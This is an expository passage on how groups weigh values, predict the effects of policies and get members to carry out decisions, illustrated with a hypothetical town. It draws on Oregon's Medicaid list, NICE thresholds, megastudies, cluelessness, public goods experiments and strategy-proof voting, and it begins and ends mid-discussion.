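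| Robert's decision | Quick | After long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: spends the money on other things | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: saves either boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought better of Robert if he took a long time to choose between two lives, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between a life and money, even if he saved Johnny in the end. Those who had read the taboo version, in which he chose between a life and money, were also more willing to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation.

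In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone describes it as routine or tragic. For example, Robert might say that the $1 million would pay for operations on other children. Such a description can be manipulative, but it can also be more accurate than the original. If the money would save other children, Robert faced a tragic choice all along. Outrage is therefore weak evidence that two values are incomparable, because a new description of the same options can remove it.

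### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1987, Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and used the money to care for more than 1,200 pregnant women. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, then needed a bone marrow transplant. His family tried to raise $100,000 for it, but he died that December (Los Angeles Times, 1991). John Kitzhaber, a doctor who was president of the state senate, argued that Oregon should cover more poor people and decide openly which treatments to leave out. In 1989, the legislature created a commission of five doctors, four members of the public, a nurse and a social worker to rank treatments.

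The commission first measured benefits in a form of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, a year in poorer health counts as less, and death counts as 0. Ten more years of life at 0.7 are worth 7 QALYs, and raising someone's health from 0.7 to 1 for ten years is worth 3. To set these values, the commission asked about 1,000 Oregonians by telephone to rate different states of health. It then divided the cost of each treatment by the QALYs gained, and in 1990 it published a draft list with the treatments that cost least per QALY at the top.

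Tooth caps ranked just above surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, two conditions that can be fatal. According to figures published in 1991 by David Hadorn, a doctor, a cap cost about $38 and improved health by 0.08 for four years, a gain of 0.32 QALYs. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy cost $4,015 and improved health by 0.71 for 48 years, a gain of about 34 QALYs. Both treatments cost just under $120 per QALY. The price of one operation would buy 105 caps, which together gain about as many QALYs as the operation.

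Many people concluded the method was absurd, and the commission withdrew the list. Hadorn thought ranking by cost-effectiveness conflicted with the "rule of rescue", people's sense that they must save an identifiable person from dying if they can. This objection is partly about whether many small benefits can outweigh a large one, a question that remains even if everyone agrees on the scale. Poor data were also part of the problem. According to CancerNetwork's *Oregon Implements Plan Using Prioritized List of Medical Services*, the commission's chair found that most of the necessary cost-effectiveness data did not exist. He called the first list "disastrous" and said the computer had made nappy rash a top priority.

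The commission then sorted treatments into 17 categories. It ranked the categories by how necessary they seemed and by their importance to the individual and society. Within each category, it ranked treatments largely by their benefits and moved those that seemed out of place. The new list had 709 entries, starting with treatment for bacterial pneumonia, and the legislature planned to pay for the first 587.

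In 1992, the federal government rejected Oregon's plan because the quality-of-life ratings undervalued the lives of disabled people. If a disability lowers a woman's rating to 0.7, ten more years of life count as 7 QALYs for her and 10 for a person in full health. Oregon dropped the ratings and put a revised plan into effect in 1994. In later versions, the commission ranked broad categories first and used cost only to break ties between treatments. It no longer used a common unit, but it still compared every treatment with every other. Its judgements were harder for outsiders to check than a formula, but the commission could correct results that nobody believed.

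### What England pays for a year of health

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) still uses a formula when advising the National Health Service (NHS) on which medicines to pay for. It divides the extra cost of a medicine by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gained, both compared with existing treatment. If a medicine costs £60,000 more and adds 2 QALYs, each QALY gained costs £30,000.

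In April 2026, NICE's standard threshold rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY, the first increase since NICE began work 26 years earlier. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine is normally good value below the lower figure and poor value above the upper one. In between, committees also consider factors such as uncertainty in the evidence. Ministers chose the new range. Regulations now give them a limited power to set the standard threshold (UK government, 2026). NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year, in addition to the 70 or so it recommends now.

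*15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports an estimate by the drug industry's trade body. A count of patients who benefit leaves out those who would have benefited if the NHS had spent the money on something else. In 2015, Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated that the NHS could gain a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) elsewhere for about £13,000. If that is still roughly right, paying £30,000 for one QALY means giving up more than two elsewhere.

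The quality weights are changing too. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) explains why the industry worries that the new weights could restrict access to medicines that improve patients' lives without extending them. Nevega Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) found in *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that the new weights assign higher values to poor health, especially severe illness. In one group of treatments, this reduced the QALYs gained by 37.5 percent and raised the cost per QALY by 61.4 percent. With that increase, a medicine that had cost £25,000 per QALY would cost about £40,000 per QALY and fail the standard cost-effectiveness test.

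The objection to Oregon's plan and the worry about the new English weights have the same source. The weight for life with a disability determines both the value of prolonging that life and the value of curing the disability. If the weight rises from 0.7 to 0.9, ten more years of life with the disability count as 9 QALYs instead of 7, but a complete cure for ten years counts as 1 instead of 3. Someone who thinks that saving a disabled person's life is worth as much as saving anyone else's, and that curing a painful condition is worth a lot, cannot express both views with a single number.

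### Whether every decision reveals a price

In September 2026, NICE published draft guidance against lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV. Bone (2026) reports in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* that NICE accepted that the injection works better than existing preventive tablets but did not find it cost-effective. Arguably, NICE has in effect put a price on avoiding HIV, and everyone who makes such decisions does the same, whether or not they admit it. If every choice between two values shows how much of one people will give up for the other, the values seem comparable after all.

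This argument is right that nobody with a limited budget can avoid trade-offs. Tetlock and colleagues note that people who declare a value infinitely important may not act as if it is. Inconsistent prices can be wasteful, as when the council chose the clinic one year and evening classes the next. For very rare diseases, NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because medicines for so few patients are hard to develop and test. At the top of that range, the NHS spends on one QALY what could buy more than eight at £35,000 each.

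But choosing between options does not show that someone could compare them. If Irene picks the mill, we can infer at most that she didn't think the pool was better. She may have thought the mill was better, equally good or impossible to compare with the pool. Even if she had chosen by tossing a coin, an economist could calculate how much health she gave up for beauty, but this figure would not be her judgement of what beauty is worth.

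A long series of consistent choices would be better evidence. Defenders of the argument can add that people who lack consistent prices risk the kind of loss the council suffered when it kept changing its plans. But the council could have avoided that loss without setting any price, by refusing any plan worse than one it had already turned down. People can also be consistent because they have adopted a policy. The English threshold rose because ministers decided to raise it, not because anyone had discovered that a year of health was worth £5,000 more. NICE's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes the thresholds as "the manifestation" of the government's choice about how much to spend on health.

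Spending also reveals little about constraints. Suppose the town spends $10,000 on guarding its ballot boxes and declines to spend $20,000. This gives a rough idea of how much the town will pay to protect an election, but it doesn't mean the town would let someone buy the election for $20,000.

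## Predicting which means will work

Residents who agree on an aim can still choose means that fail. Suppose all 900 want more people in work, so the town starts a free bus to an industrial estate. The bus doesn't help a parent who can't find childcare. It might also put the local taxi firm out of business and leave disabled residents without a ride to hospital.

In "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why actions have unexpected effects. People may lack the knowledge they need. They may make mistakes, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so much that they ignore later ones. They may follow a basic value that requires an action whatever its results. A public prediction may also change what people do. Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer encouraged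 them to form unions, which helped to prevent it.

Some plausible ideas have the opposite of their intended effect. One example in 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* is Scared Straight, an American programme that took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Randomised trials found that it made them more likely to offend.

### Knowledge that planners cannot collect

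Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that central planners can never have all the knowledge they need. He accepted that experts may be best placed to hold scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge is about particular times and places, and many people each hold a little of it. A shipper, for example, may make a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics leave such facts out, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality in ways that may matter for the decision. The council might learn from a survey that 60 people travel home from the industrial estate each evening. A bus driver would know that their late shift ends at 10.15, so a last bus at 10 would be useless to them.

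Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". That person also has to fit his plans in with everyone else's, and Hayek thought prices give him most of the information he needs to do so. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin without having to know why the price rose.

Prices are a poorer guide to need, because what people will pay depends on how much money they have. But Hayek's point about local knowledge still applies to services the town provides for free. For instance, the council could let bus drivers adjust the timetable. Drivers would miss some needs too, because they meet the people who take the bus but not those who have given up on it.

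### Fixing one defect at a time

If the town cannot fix every problem, fixing only some of them can make things worse, as the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956.

Suppose one firm sells all the town's cement, and its factory gives off harmful dust. The firm can sell Q truckloads a week at a price of 12 − Q, in hundreds of dollars. Each truckload costs 2 to make and causes 6 in harm. The value of Q truckloads to buyers is 12Q − Q²/2, so the net benefit to everyone, after production costs and harm, is 4Q − Q²/2.

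| Situation | Truckloads a week | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax on dust | 5 | 7.5 |
| Competition, no tax on dust | 10 | −10 |
| Monopoly, tax equal to the harm | 2 | 6 |
| Competition, tax equal to the harm | 4 | 8 |

The town gains only if it both breaks up the cement monopoly and taxes the dust. The monopolist makes the most profit by selling 5 truckloads. Competition alone would bring the price down to the production cost of 2 and double sales. Buyers would benefit, but the extra dust would do more harm than the extra cement would do good. Taxing the dust alone would also make things worse, because the firm already produces only slightly more than it should and would then produce too little.

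The theorem applies to more than monopolies and dust. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the mathematics. Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the welfare that n goods produce, and let G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe the combinations of goods that the economy can make. Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the rates at which F and G change as the amount of good i rises. At the best combination, every good i meets this condition:

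Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

In other words, the rate at which one good can replace another without changing welfare equals the rate at which producers can switch from one to the other. Now suppose that something keeps one of these conditions from holding, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1. The best combination still available then meets a different condition:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Gᵢ/Gₙ) × (1 + μHᵢ/βGᵢ)/(1 + μHₙ/βGₙ)

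Here Hᵢ is the effect of a little more of good i on the condition that has gone wrong, and β and μ reflect how much the limits on production and that condition, respectively, reduce welfare. The final fraction equals 1 only in special cases, so the best policy is usually to depart from the original conditions for the other goods too. Wiens argues that the same reasoning applies to values. If a society cannot reach the ideal balance between freedom and equality, it should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between freedom and security.

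Economists disagree about what to do when nobody knows which way to adjust a policy. In 1977, Yew-Kwang Ng argued for following the rule that would be best in an ideal economy. Suppose the loss from a wrong tax rate is the square of its distance from the best rate, and the best rate is equally likely to be 3 points above or 3 points below the ideal economy's rate. Using the ideal economy's rate then gives a loss of 9. Moving 1 point away from it in either direction gives a loss of either 4 or 16, which averages 10.

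Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, replies that this argument supports leaving the tax at its current rate, whatever that is, because a policymaker who doesn't know which way to move faces the same odds from any starting point. He also rejects the assumption that losses keep growing faster. If they did, a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce the whole community's welfare to zero, when people would actually just stop buying peanuts. Without that assumption, there is no general case for or against changing the tax, so the town has to find out how the cement market affects everything else.

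### How well experts predict results

One way to find out which means will work is to test many at once. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a very large field experiment that compares many treatments on one sample, using the same measured outcome. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known example, in which 30 scientists from 15 American universities designed 54 four-week programmes to get people to exercise and tested them on 61,293 members of a gym chain.

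About 45 percent of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9 and 27 percent. The most successful one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8 percent, or about four programmes, had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. With so many programmes, one or two would probably have passed an ordinary significance test for lasting benefits by chance, even if none of them had a lasting effect.

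Impartial judges, including professors of public health and professionals in applied behavioural science, predicted which programmes would work best, but their forecasts had almost no correlation with the results. The programmes were fairly similar, so they were hard to rank. The same judges could probably have predicted that a free clinic would get more visitors than one that charged $200.

In a 2018 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, experts predicted how hard people would work at a simple online task under different incentives. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. A council that has to rely on predictions should therefore average several, though this won't correct errors that the forecasters share.

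### From published studies to ordinary practice

Published studies can also lead the town to overestimate how well a measure will work. In a 2022 paper, DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared two sets of trials of "nudges", such as reminders and simpler forms. In trials from academic journals, nudges increased the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials run by two units that work with American governments, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. If the town sent a reminder to all 900 residents, it would expect about 78 more people to respond based on the academic average, but only about 13 based on the government average.

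DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which has a larger effect when trials are small. Suppose the true effect is 1.4 points and a small trial has a standard error of 4 points. Its estimate then has to be about 8 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published benefit from such trials will be several times too large.

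Results can also change from place to place. Eva Vivalt examined 635 studies of 20 kinds of development programme, such as cash transfers and deworming, in a 2020 paper. Someone who used earlier results to predict the effect of the same kind of programme in another study would typically get its direction right about 61 percent of the time. Many effects were close to zero, so small differences could change their direction. Government-run programmes also tended to have smaller effects than those run by researchers or charities.

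*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) reports a test of well-known psychological techniques in 63 countries. Their average effects on beliefs and support for climate policies ranged from zero to very small. None did much to increase the effort people put into a tree-planting task, and some reduced it, including correcting people's mistaken beliefs about how many others share their concern.

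More recent trials have also found small or disappointing effects. In a 2025 megastudy led by Angela Duckworth, about 140,000 American teachers received different kinds of weekly email. The best kind raised their pupils' progress in an online maths programme by about 5 percent, or 3.3 percent after correcting for the luck usually involved in the top result among many. In another trial, Baby's First Years, researchers gave 1,000 low-income American mothers either $333 or $20 a month. After a year, the larger payments seemed to have changed the babies' brain activity. But in 2025, the researchers reported no significant differences in brain activity, language or behaviour at age four. The payments may still have helped the families in other ways.

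An intervention with a small effect can be worth using if it costs little. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* (2025) cites a trial with 689,693 people in which two text messages before a doctor's appointment raised vaccination rates by 5 percent.

### What a randomised trial can tell the town

Suppose the town gives free bus passes to 200 adults, chosen at random from 400. A year later, 90 of those with passes have jobs, compared with 70 of the others. Because the choice was random, the two groups were probably similar to begin with, so the town can be fairly confident that the difference is not due to more motivated people applying for passes. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points, but with groups of this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to nearly 20.

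The trial does not show what would happen if everyone had a pass. If the industrial estate has a fixed number of vacancies, people with passes may have taken jobs that people without them would have got. In the worst case, 80 people in each group would have had jobs anyway, and the passes created none. The town could check this by comparing towns with passes to towns without, but other towns would need to take part.

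The average effect can also hide losses to some people. A trial can compare groups that researchers identified in advance, such as parents and people without children, but it cannot show how a particular resident would have fared without the pass.

Anyone who wants to repeat a successful programme elsewhere needs to know why it worked. In the 1980s, a large trial in Tennessee found that pupils in smaller classes got better test results. When California cut class sizes statewide from 1996, it had to hire many teachers who were not fully qualified, and the benefits were much less clear. The Tennessee trial had measured the effect of small classes when there were enough good teachers. Similarly, a council that wants to copy another town's clinic needs to know whether the clinic relied on something its own town lacks, such as a local doctor.

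### Consequences nobody can trace

Trials usually follow people for months or years, but the effects of a decision continue after that. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and nobody today can know what will eventually follow from their own decisions.

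Lenman directs the argument at consequentialists, who hold that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. Many acts affect who is born. Even a new bus line changes who meets whom and when couples conceive, so in time different children will be born, who will have different children of their own. The council can foresee only a tiny part of the total effects. If the right choice is the one with the best consequences overall, the council seems to have almost no idea which choice that is.

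Hilary Greaves replied in "Cluelessness" (2016) by distinguishing two kinds of case. In cases of simple cluelessness, there is no more reason to expect a distant effect from one act than from the other. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might not helping. If C is a possible distant outcome and v(C) its value, the expected difference that an act A makes is the sum, over all such outcomes, of

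v(C) × [P(C if A) − P(C if not A)]

If the two probabilities are equal for every outcome, the sum is zero. The unforeseeable effects then cancel out in expectation, though not in fact, and the person can decide based on what she can foresee.

This reply relies on the principle that people should treat two possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour either. Lenman doubts this principle because the probabilities it gives can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Greaves thinks it is reasonable here because each story about what might follow from helping has a matching story about not helping.

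In cases of complex cluelessness, people have reasons to expect important distant effects, both good and bad, but no clear way to weigh them. Milan Griffes's *What consequences?* (2017) gives the example of 12 million bed nets that a charity funded in Uganda. The nets prevent malaria and save children's lives, but they might also put local suppliers out of business or give rebel groups more recruits. Griffes claims only that we don't know how likely these effects are compared with good side effects. We have no reason to expect the good and bad possibilities to cancel out, because they aren't symmetrical.

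### Replies to complex cluelessness

If someone assigns a probability to each distant effect and calculates an expected value, a small change in the probabilities can turn the result from positive to negative. Suppose the clinic's foreseeable benefits are worth 10 units, and its distant effects will be worth either 1,000 or −1,000. If the two are equally likely, the clinic has an expected value of 10. If the chance of the good result is 49 percent, the expected value is −10. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the chance is 49 or 50 percent.

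Other philosophers use imprecise probabilities, which represent uncertainty as a range. If the chance of a good result could be anything from 40 to 60 percent, the clinic's expected value lies between −190 and 210. Under a common rule, one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher throughout the range, so the clinic is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. This approach avoids false precision but gives the council no guidance. Even if the foreseeable benefits were ten times as large, the expected value would run from −100 to 300, and the clinic still would not count as better than doing nothing. The same is true of almost any project with large and uncertain distant effects.

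The council could instead consider only the effects it can foresee. This fits how people assign blame, since nobody blames the doctor who treated Hitler as a baby. But the council would still have to decide where to stop. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) includes a dialogue about safer seat belts. They save lives, but the survivors will eat meat, and if the suffering of farm animals counts, seat belts may do more harm than good. Safer cars also lead to more driving and more car parks, which might prevent suffering among wild animals, but more driving adds to climate change. The verdict changes with each effect mentioned, so it depends on where the conversation stops.

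The example relies on controversial judgements about animals, and a council could refuse to consider effects for which it has no good evidence. But this practical rule gives no reason to think that the ignored effects are small or cancel out. Others argue that saving lives and relieving poverty usually have good long-term effects too, so short-term benefits are a reasonable proxy for long-term ones. This may be true, but it is a claim about the distant future and also lacks good evidence.

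Lenman concludes that consequentialists are wrong about what makes acts right. A doctor can have a duty to her patient that does not depend on everything that will happen over the next thousand years. But as Greaves points out, people who are not consequentialists also care about doing good. Anyone who wants to help others and cares how things turn out for them has some version of the problem.

### Pilots, reversible steps and robust choices

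A pilot can help when the town is mainly uncertain about results it will be able to observe. Suppose the bus line has an even chance of being worth 10 units or −8. Starting it at once has an expected value of 1. A pilot that costs 1 unit and always predicts correctly whether the line will succeed raises the expected value to 4, because the town would go ahead only in the good case. If the pilot is right 80 percent of the time, the expected value is 2.2. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, the expected value is 0.4, and the town would do better to start the line without a pilot.

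A pilot can be misleading because it is temporary. Few residents would sell their car for a bus service that might end in three months, so a trial could underestimate how many people would use a permanent line. It could also overestimate ridership if the town assigned its best drivers to the trial. And the pilot can't show how the line would affect the town in 50 years.

Reversible steps limit the damage when a prediction is wrong. The town could rent buses before building a depot. Other projects are harder to try temporarily, since a doctor, for example, may refuse to move for a one-year contract. Some decisions are also less reversible than they look. In its early years, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, promoted well-paid jobs as a way to fund charities. Many people still think this is its main recommendation, although it has said several times that it isn't.

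A robust choice does fairly well under every forecast that the town takes seriously. Suppose the industrial estate may close. The bus line would be worth 12 units if the estate stays open and −4 if it closes, while the clinic would be worth 5 and 4 units, respectively. The bus line has the higher expected value if the chance that the estate stays open is above 53 percent. A council that can't tell whether the chance is nearer 40 or 70 percent might choose the clinic, which is useful either way. If the estate then stays open, the town gets 7 units less than it would have from the bus line.

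Some people apply the same idea to the distant future and support things that seem useful whatever happens, such as cooperation, good institutions and better forecasting. Buhler (2025), in *Quick takeaways from Griffes’ Doing good while clueless*, objects that people who are clueless about the future cannot know that these are useful either. Griffes compared humanity to a spacecraft without a complete map, whose crew needs good intentions and the ability to see ahead. Buhler asks why good intentions would help if nobody has any idea where the ship is going. This objection is strong against claims about the very long run, but much weaker over a few decades, where there is some evidence about which institutions serve people well.

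Before acting on its own forecast, a group should also find out what others think. 80,000 Hours describes the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several groups can start a risky project alone. Suppose ten groups consider a project that would do harm, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it good. If their errors are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will go ahead. Requiring a majority to agree would make the project very unlikely to proceed.

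People can also rely on the duties of familiar roles. A nurse, a teacher or a bus driver can usually do good without predicting much, because many others have done the same job and learned from the results. Their duties give them a reason to act even when they can't assess distant effects. But a profession can be wrong for a long time. In 1847, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer patients died on his ward when doctors washed their hands. His colleagues came to regard him as a crank, partly because he communicated his ideas badly, and went back to their usual practice. Thousands of patients died of infections over the following decades while their doctors did what the profession expected.

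## Getting members to carry out what was decided

Even when residents agree on a goal, a plan that would succeed if everyone did their part can fail because people do what suits them better. Residents may leave the work to others or exaggerate what they need. Staff may try to improve the figure the council checks instead of achieving what it is meant to measure.

### Free-riding

Economists study the temptation to leave the work to others with the public goods game. Four players each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. If gᵢ is what player i contributes, that player ends up with

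20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

| Players who contribute all 20 tokens | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

All four players do better if everyone contributes than if nobody does. But whatever the others do, each player ends up with 12 more tokens by keeping their 20 than by contributing them.

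In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999, published 2000), Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds of this game in its basic form. In another ten rounds, players saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce the others' earnings. Punishing someone brought no direct return, so players who cared only about their own earnings should never have done it.

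| Groups | Punishment possible | Average contribution | Contribution in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same four players throughout | no | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same four players throughout | yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New groups every round | no | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New groups every round | yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Players punished others more heavily the further their contributions fell below the average. In the fixed groups, 89 percent of those punished for holding something back gave more in the next round. Players seem to have punished out of anger. In a separate questionnaire, people imagined meeting someone who had contributed 2 when the others had contributed between 14 and 18, and rated their annoyance at 5.7 out of 7 on average.

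In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40 percent less than groups that could not. By the last round, they earned about 20 percent more if their members stayed the same and 10 percent more if their members changed. The changing groups took nine rounds to start earning more, so punishment lowered their total earnings over the whole game. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton later ran the game for 50 rounds with fixed groups, and punishment then clearly raised earnings.

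Players can also punish those who contribute a lot. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. They define antisocial punishment as punishing a player who contributed at least as much as the punisher. The table shows average contributions in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
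| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions were lowest where antisocial punishment was most common. One explanation for antisocial punishment is revenge, since players who had been punished in one round tended to punish high contributors in the next. But this pattern was strong in only seven of the 16 cities, so players probably had other motives too, such as resentment of people who make others look selfish.

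Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where the rule of law is weak and where more people excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. The data cover only 16 groups of students, and many other differences between the countries could explain this correlation. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) combined 83 studies and similarly found that punishment works better in societies where people trust one another. A town whose residents distrust each other might therefore do better to let an official impose fines than to rely on neighbours to punish each other.

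### Large groups and shared resources

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups find it harder than small ones to act in their common interest. Suppose clearing a ditch takes $10 worth of effort and saves the people living beside it $100 in flood damage, shared equally. If five people live there, each saves $20, so any of them would gain by doing the job alone. If 50 people live there, each saves only $2, so nobody has a selfish reason to do it alone. Olson concluded that large groups need coercion or a private reward for those who take part, such as the insurance that a trade union offers only to its members.

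The argument that members of larger groups have less reason to contribute assumes that the benefit is divided among them. If clean air is worth $20 to each person however many others breathe it, adding people does not reduce anyone's reason to pay for it, and there are more people who might pay. Size can still matter because it is harder to notice who is not contributing in a larger group.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that groups can often manage shared resources without private owners or a central authority. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let residents send only as many cows to the common pasture in summer as they could feed through the winter. This kept herds small, and neighbours could easily check that the rule was followed. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so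 everyone got a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took another fisher's spot would meet the person entitled to it.

In the arrangements that lasted, it was clear who could use the resource, and the users could change the rules. They or people answerable to them kept watch, penalties started small, and there was an easy way to settle disputes. Ostrom also described failures, such as fisheries where so many newcomers arrived that the old users could not agree on limits. Her cases show that self-government is possible but not how often it succeeds, because she did not choose them at random. Most of them also involved people who lived near each other and expected to keep doing so, neither of which is true of the people who share the atmosphere.

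### Causes that many people value a little

Free-riding also affects causes that people support for moral reasons. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something, such as less poverty in distant countries, that many people want to exist even if they don't personally benefit from it.

Suppose each of the town's 900 residents cares 100 times as much about a dollar spent on themselves as about a dollar spent on fighting poverty abroad. Nobody donates on their own, but if all 900 give a dollar, each gives up one dollar and the total funds $900 of poverty relief, which each values as much as $9 spent on themselves. Everyone is better off by their own standards. So a resident who would never donate alone can consistently vote for a tax that makes everyone pay.

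Forethought applies this to a distant future in which people decide how to use whole galaxies. Even fairly selfish people could then agree to spend most of their resources on shared ideals. In one of its calculations, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, and each cares 5 billion times as much about private projects as about the shared cause. The cause gets $99 trillion if they coordinate and nothing if they don't. If one person owned everything, the cause would also get nothing, because there would be nobody to make a deal with.

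The argument holds only if people share some values but not all. If they shared none, they would have nothing to fund together, and if they shared all, they would not need a deal. There must also be enough people with resources of their own, and some way to make them pay.

The result also depends on how people's wants change as they get richer. The calculation assumes that each extra dollar spent on private projects is worth about as much as the last. If people instead stop wanting more for themselves beyond some point, a single ruler might leave more for the shared cause than a million people would, because only one person's wants have to be met first. And if people give a fixed share of their income however much good each dollar does, coordination makes no difference. Forethought concedes that this fits how people give today, which weakens the case for expecting large gains.

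Voluntary contracts are an alternative to taxes, but they are also vulnerable to free-riding. If a contract takes effect only when all 900 residents sign, one stubborn or confused person can block it. Suppose instead that it takes effect once 810 sign, and each signatory then pays a dollar. A resident who provides the deciding signature gains the equivalent of 7.1 dollars, because her one dollar brings about 810 dollars of poverty relief. If the contract would have taken effect anyway, she loses almost a dollar. Signing is therefore worthwhile only if her signature would be decisive in at least 12 percent of the cases in which the contract takes effect. If each of the others has a 90 percent chance of signing, it would be decisive in only about 8 percent of those cases, so she should refuse, and the others can reason the same way.

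Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax people but answers to many of them. It also considers a less familiar solution, which relies on a person expecting many others who reason as she does to make the same choice. Her contribution is then a sign that they will contribute too, and she may treat that as a reason to give. Whether this is a good reason is disputed, because her choice does not cause theirs.

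Taxes also make people pay for causes they don't value, and a majority can agree on a bad cause. Forethought gives the example of excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Coordination helps people get what they jointly want, so its value depends on what they want.

### Misreporting what one wants

Before a town can carry out what its residents want, they have to say honestly what that is. In the earlier example of a majority cycle, if the town first votes between the clinic and the school and then between the winner and the bus line, sincere voting leads to the bus line, which is group A's last choice.

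A can do better by pretending to prefer the school to the clinic. The school then wins the first vote and beats the bus line, both times with the support of A and B. A gets its second choice instead of its last, while C gets its last choice instead of its first and cannot prevent this by changing its own votes.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. Take any voting rule that meets these conditions:

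- It picks a single winner from people's rankings, without using chance.
- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- At least three options can win.

If nobody can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite among those options always wins.

The theorem implies that someone could gain by lying in some situation, but not that such situations are common. A single resident among 900 will seldom change the result, and she would need to know how the others will vote. The danger is greater when each group votes as a bloc or sends one delegate to the council. Misreporting can also lead to a better outcome. With the first set of gains in the opening example, the school had the highest total, so A's false vote would have raised total well-being. But a council that saw only the votes would believe that 600 residents preferred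 the school to the clinic, when 600 preferred the clinic.

When one of the conditions doesn't hold, some rules make it safe to vote honestly. If preferences are single-peaked, as with the number of buses, the town can ask for everyone's favourite and pick the median. A resident who wants more buses than the median gains nothing by asking for even more, because that doesn't change the median. The town could also draw one ballot at random and follow it. This gives nobody a reason to lie, but the town might end up with a project that 899 residents dislike.

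### The cost of rewarding honesty

Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. In a method the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, each person states what every option is worth to them in money, and the group picks the option with the highest total. Anyone whose report changes the result then pays what the others lose because of the change.

Suppose each of the three groups sends a delegate, and the gains in the opening example are in thousands of dollars.

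| | Clinic | School | Bus line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 11 | 4 |

The school wins. Without B, the clinic would have won, and A and C would have got 7 in total. They get only 5 from the school, so B pays 2. A and C pay nothing, because the school would have won without either of them. If A claimed that the clinic was worth 10, the clinic would win by 12 to 11. But A would have to pay 5, because B and C would get 2 from the clinic instead of 7 from the school. The clinic is worth only 5 to A, so A would end up with nothing instead of the 4 A gets by being honest.

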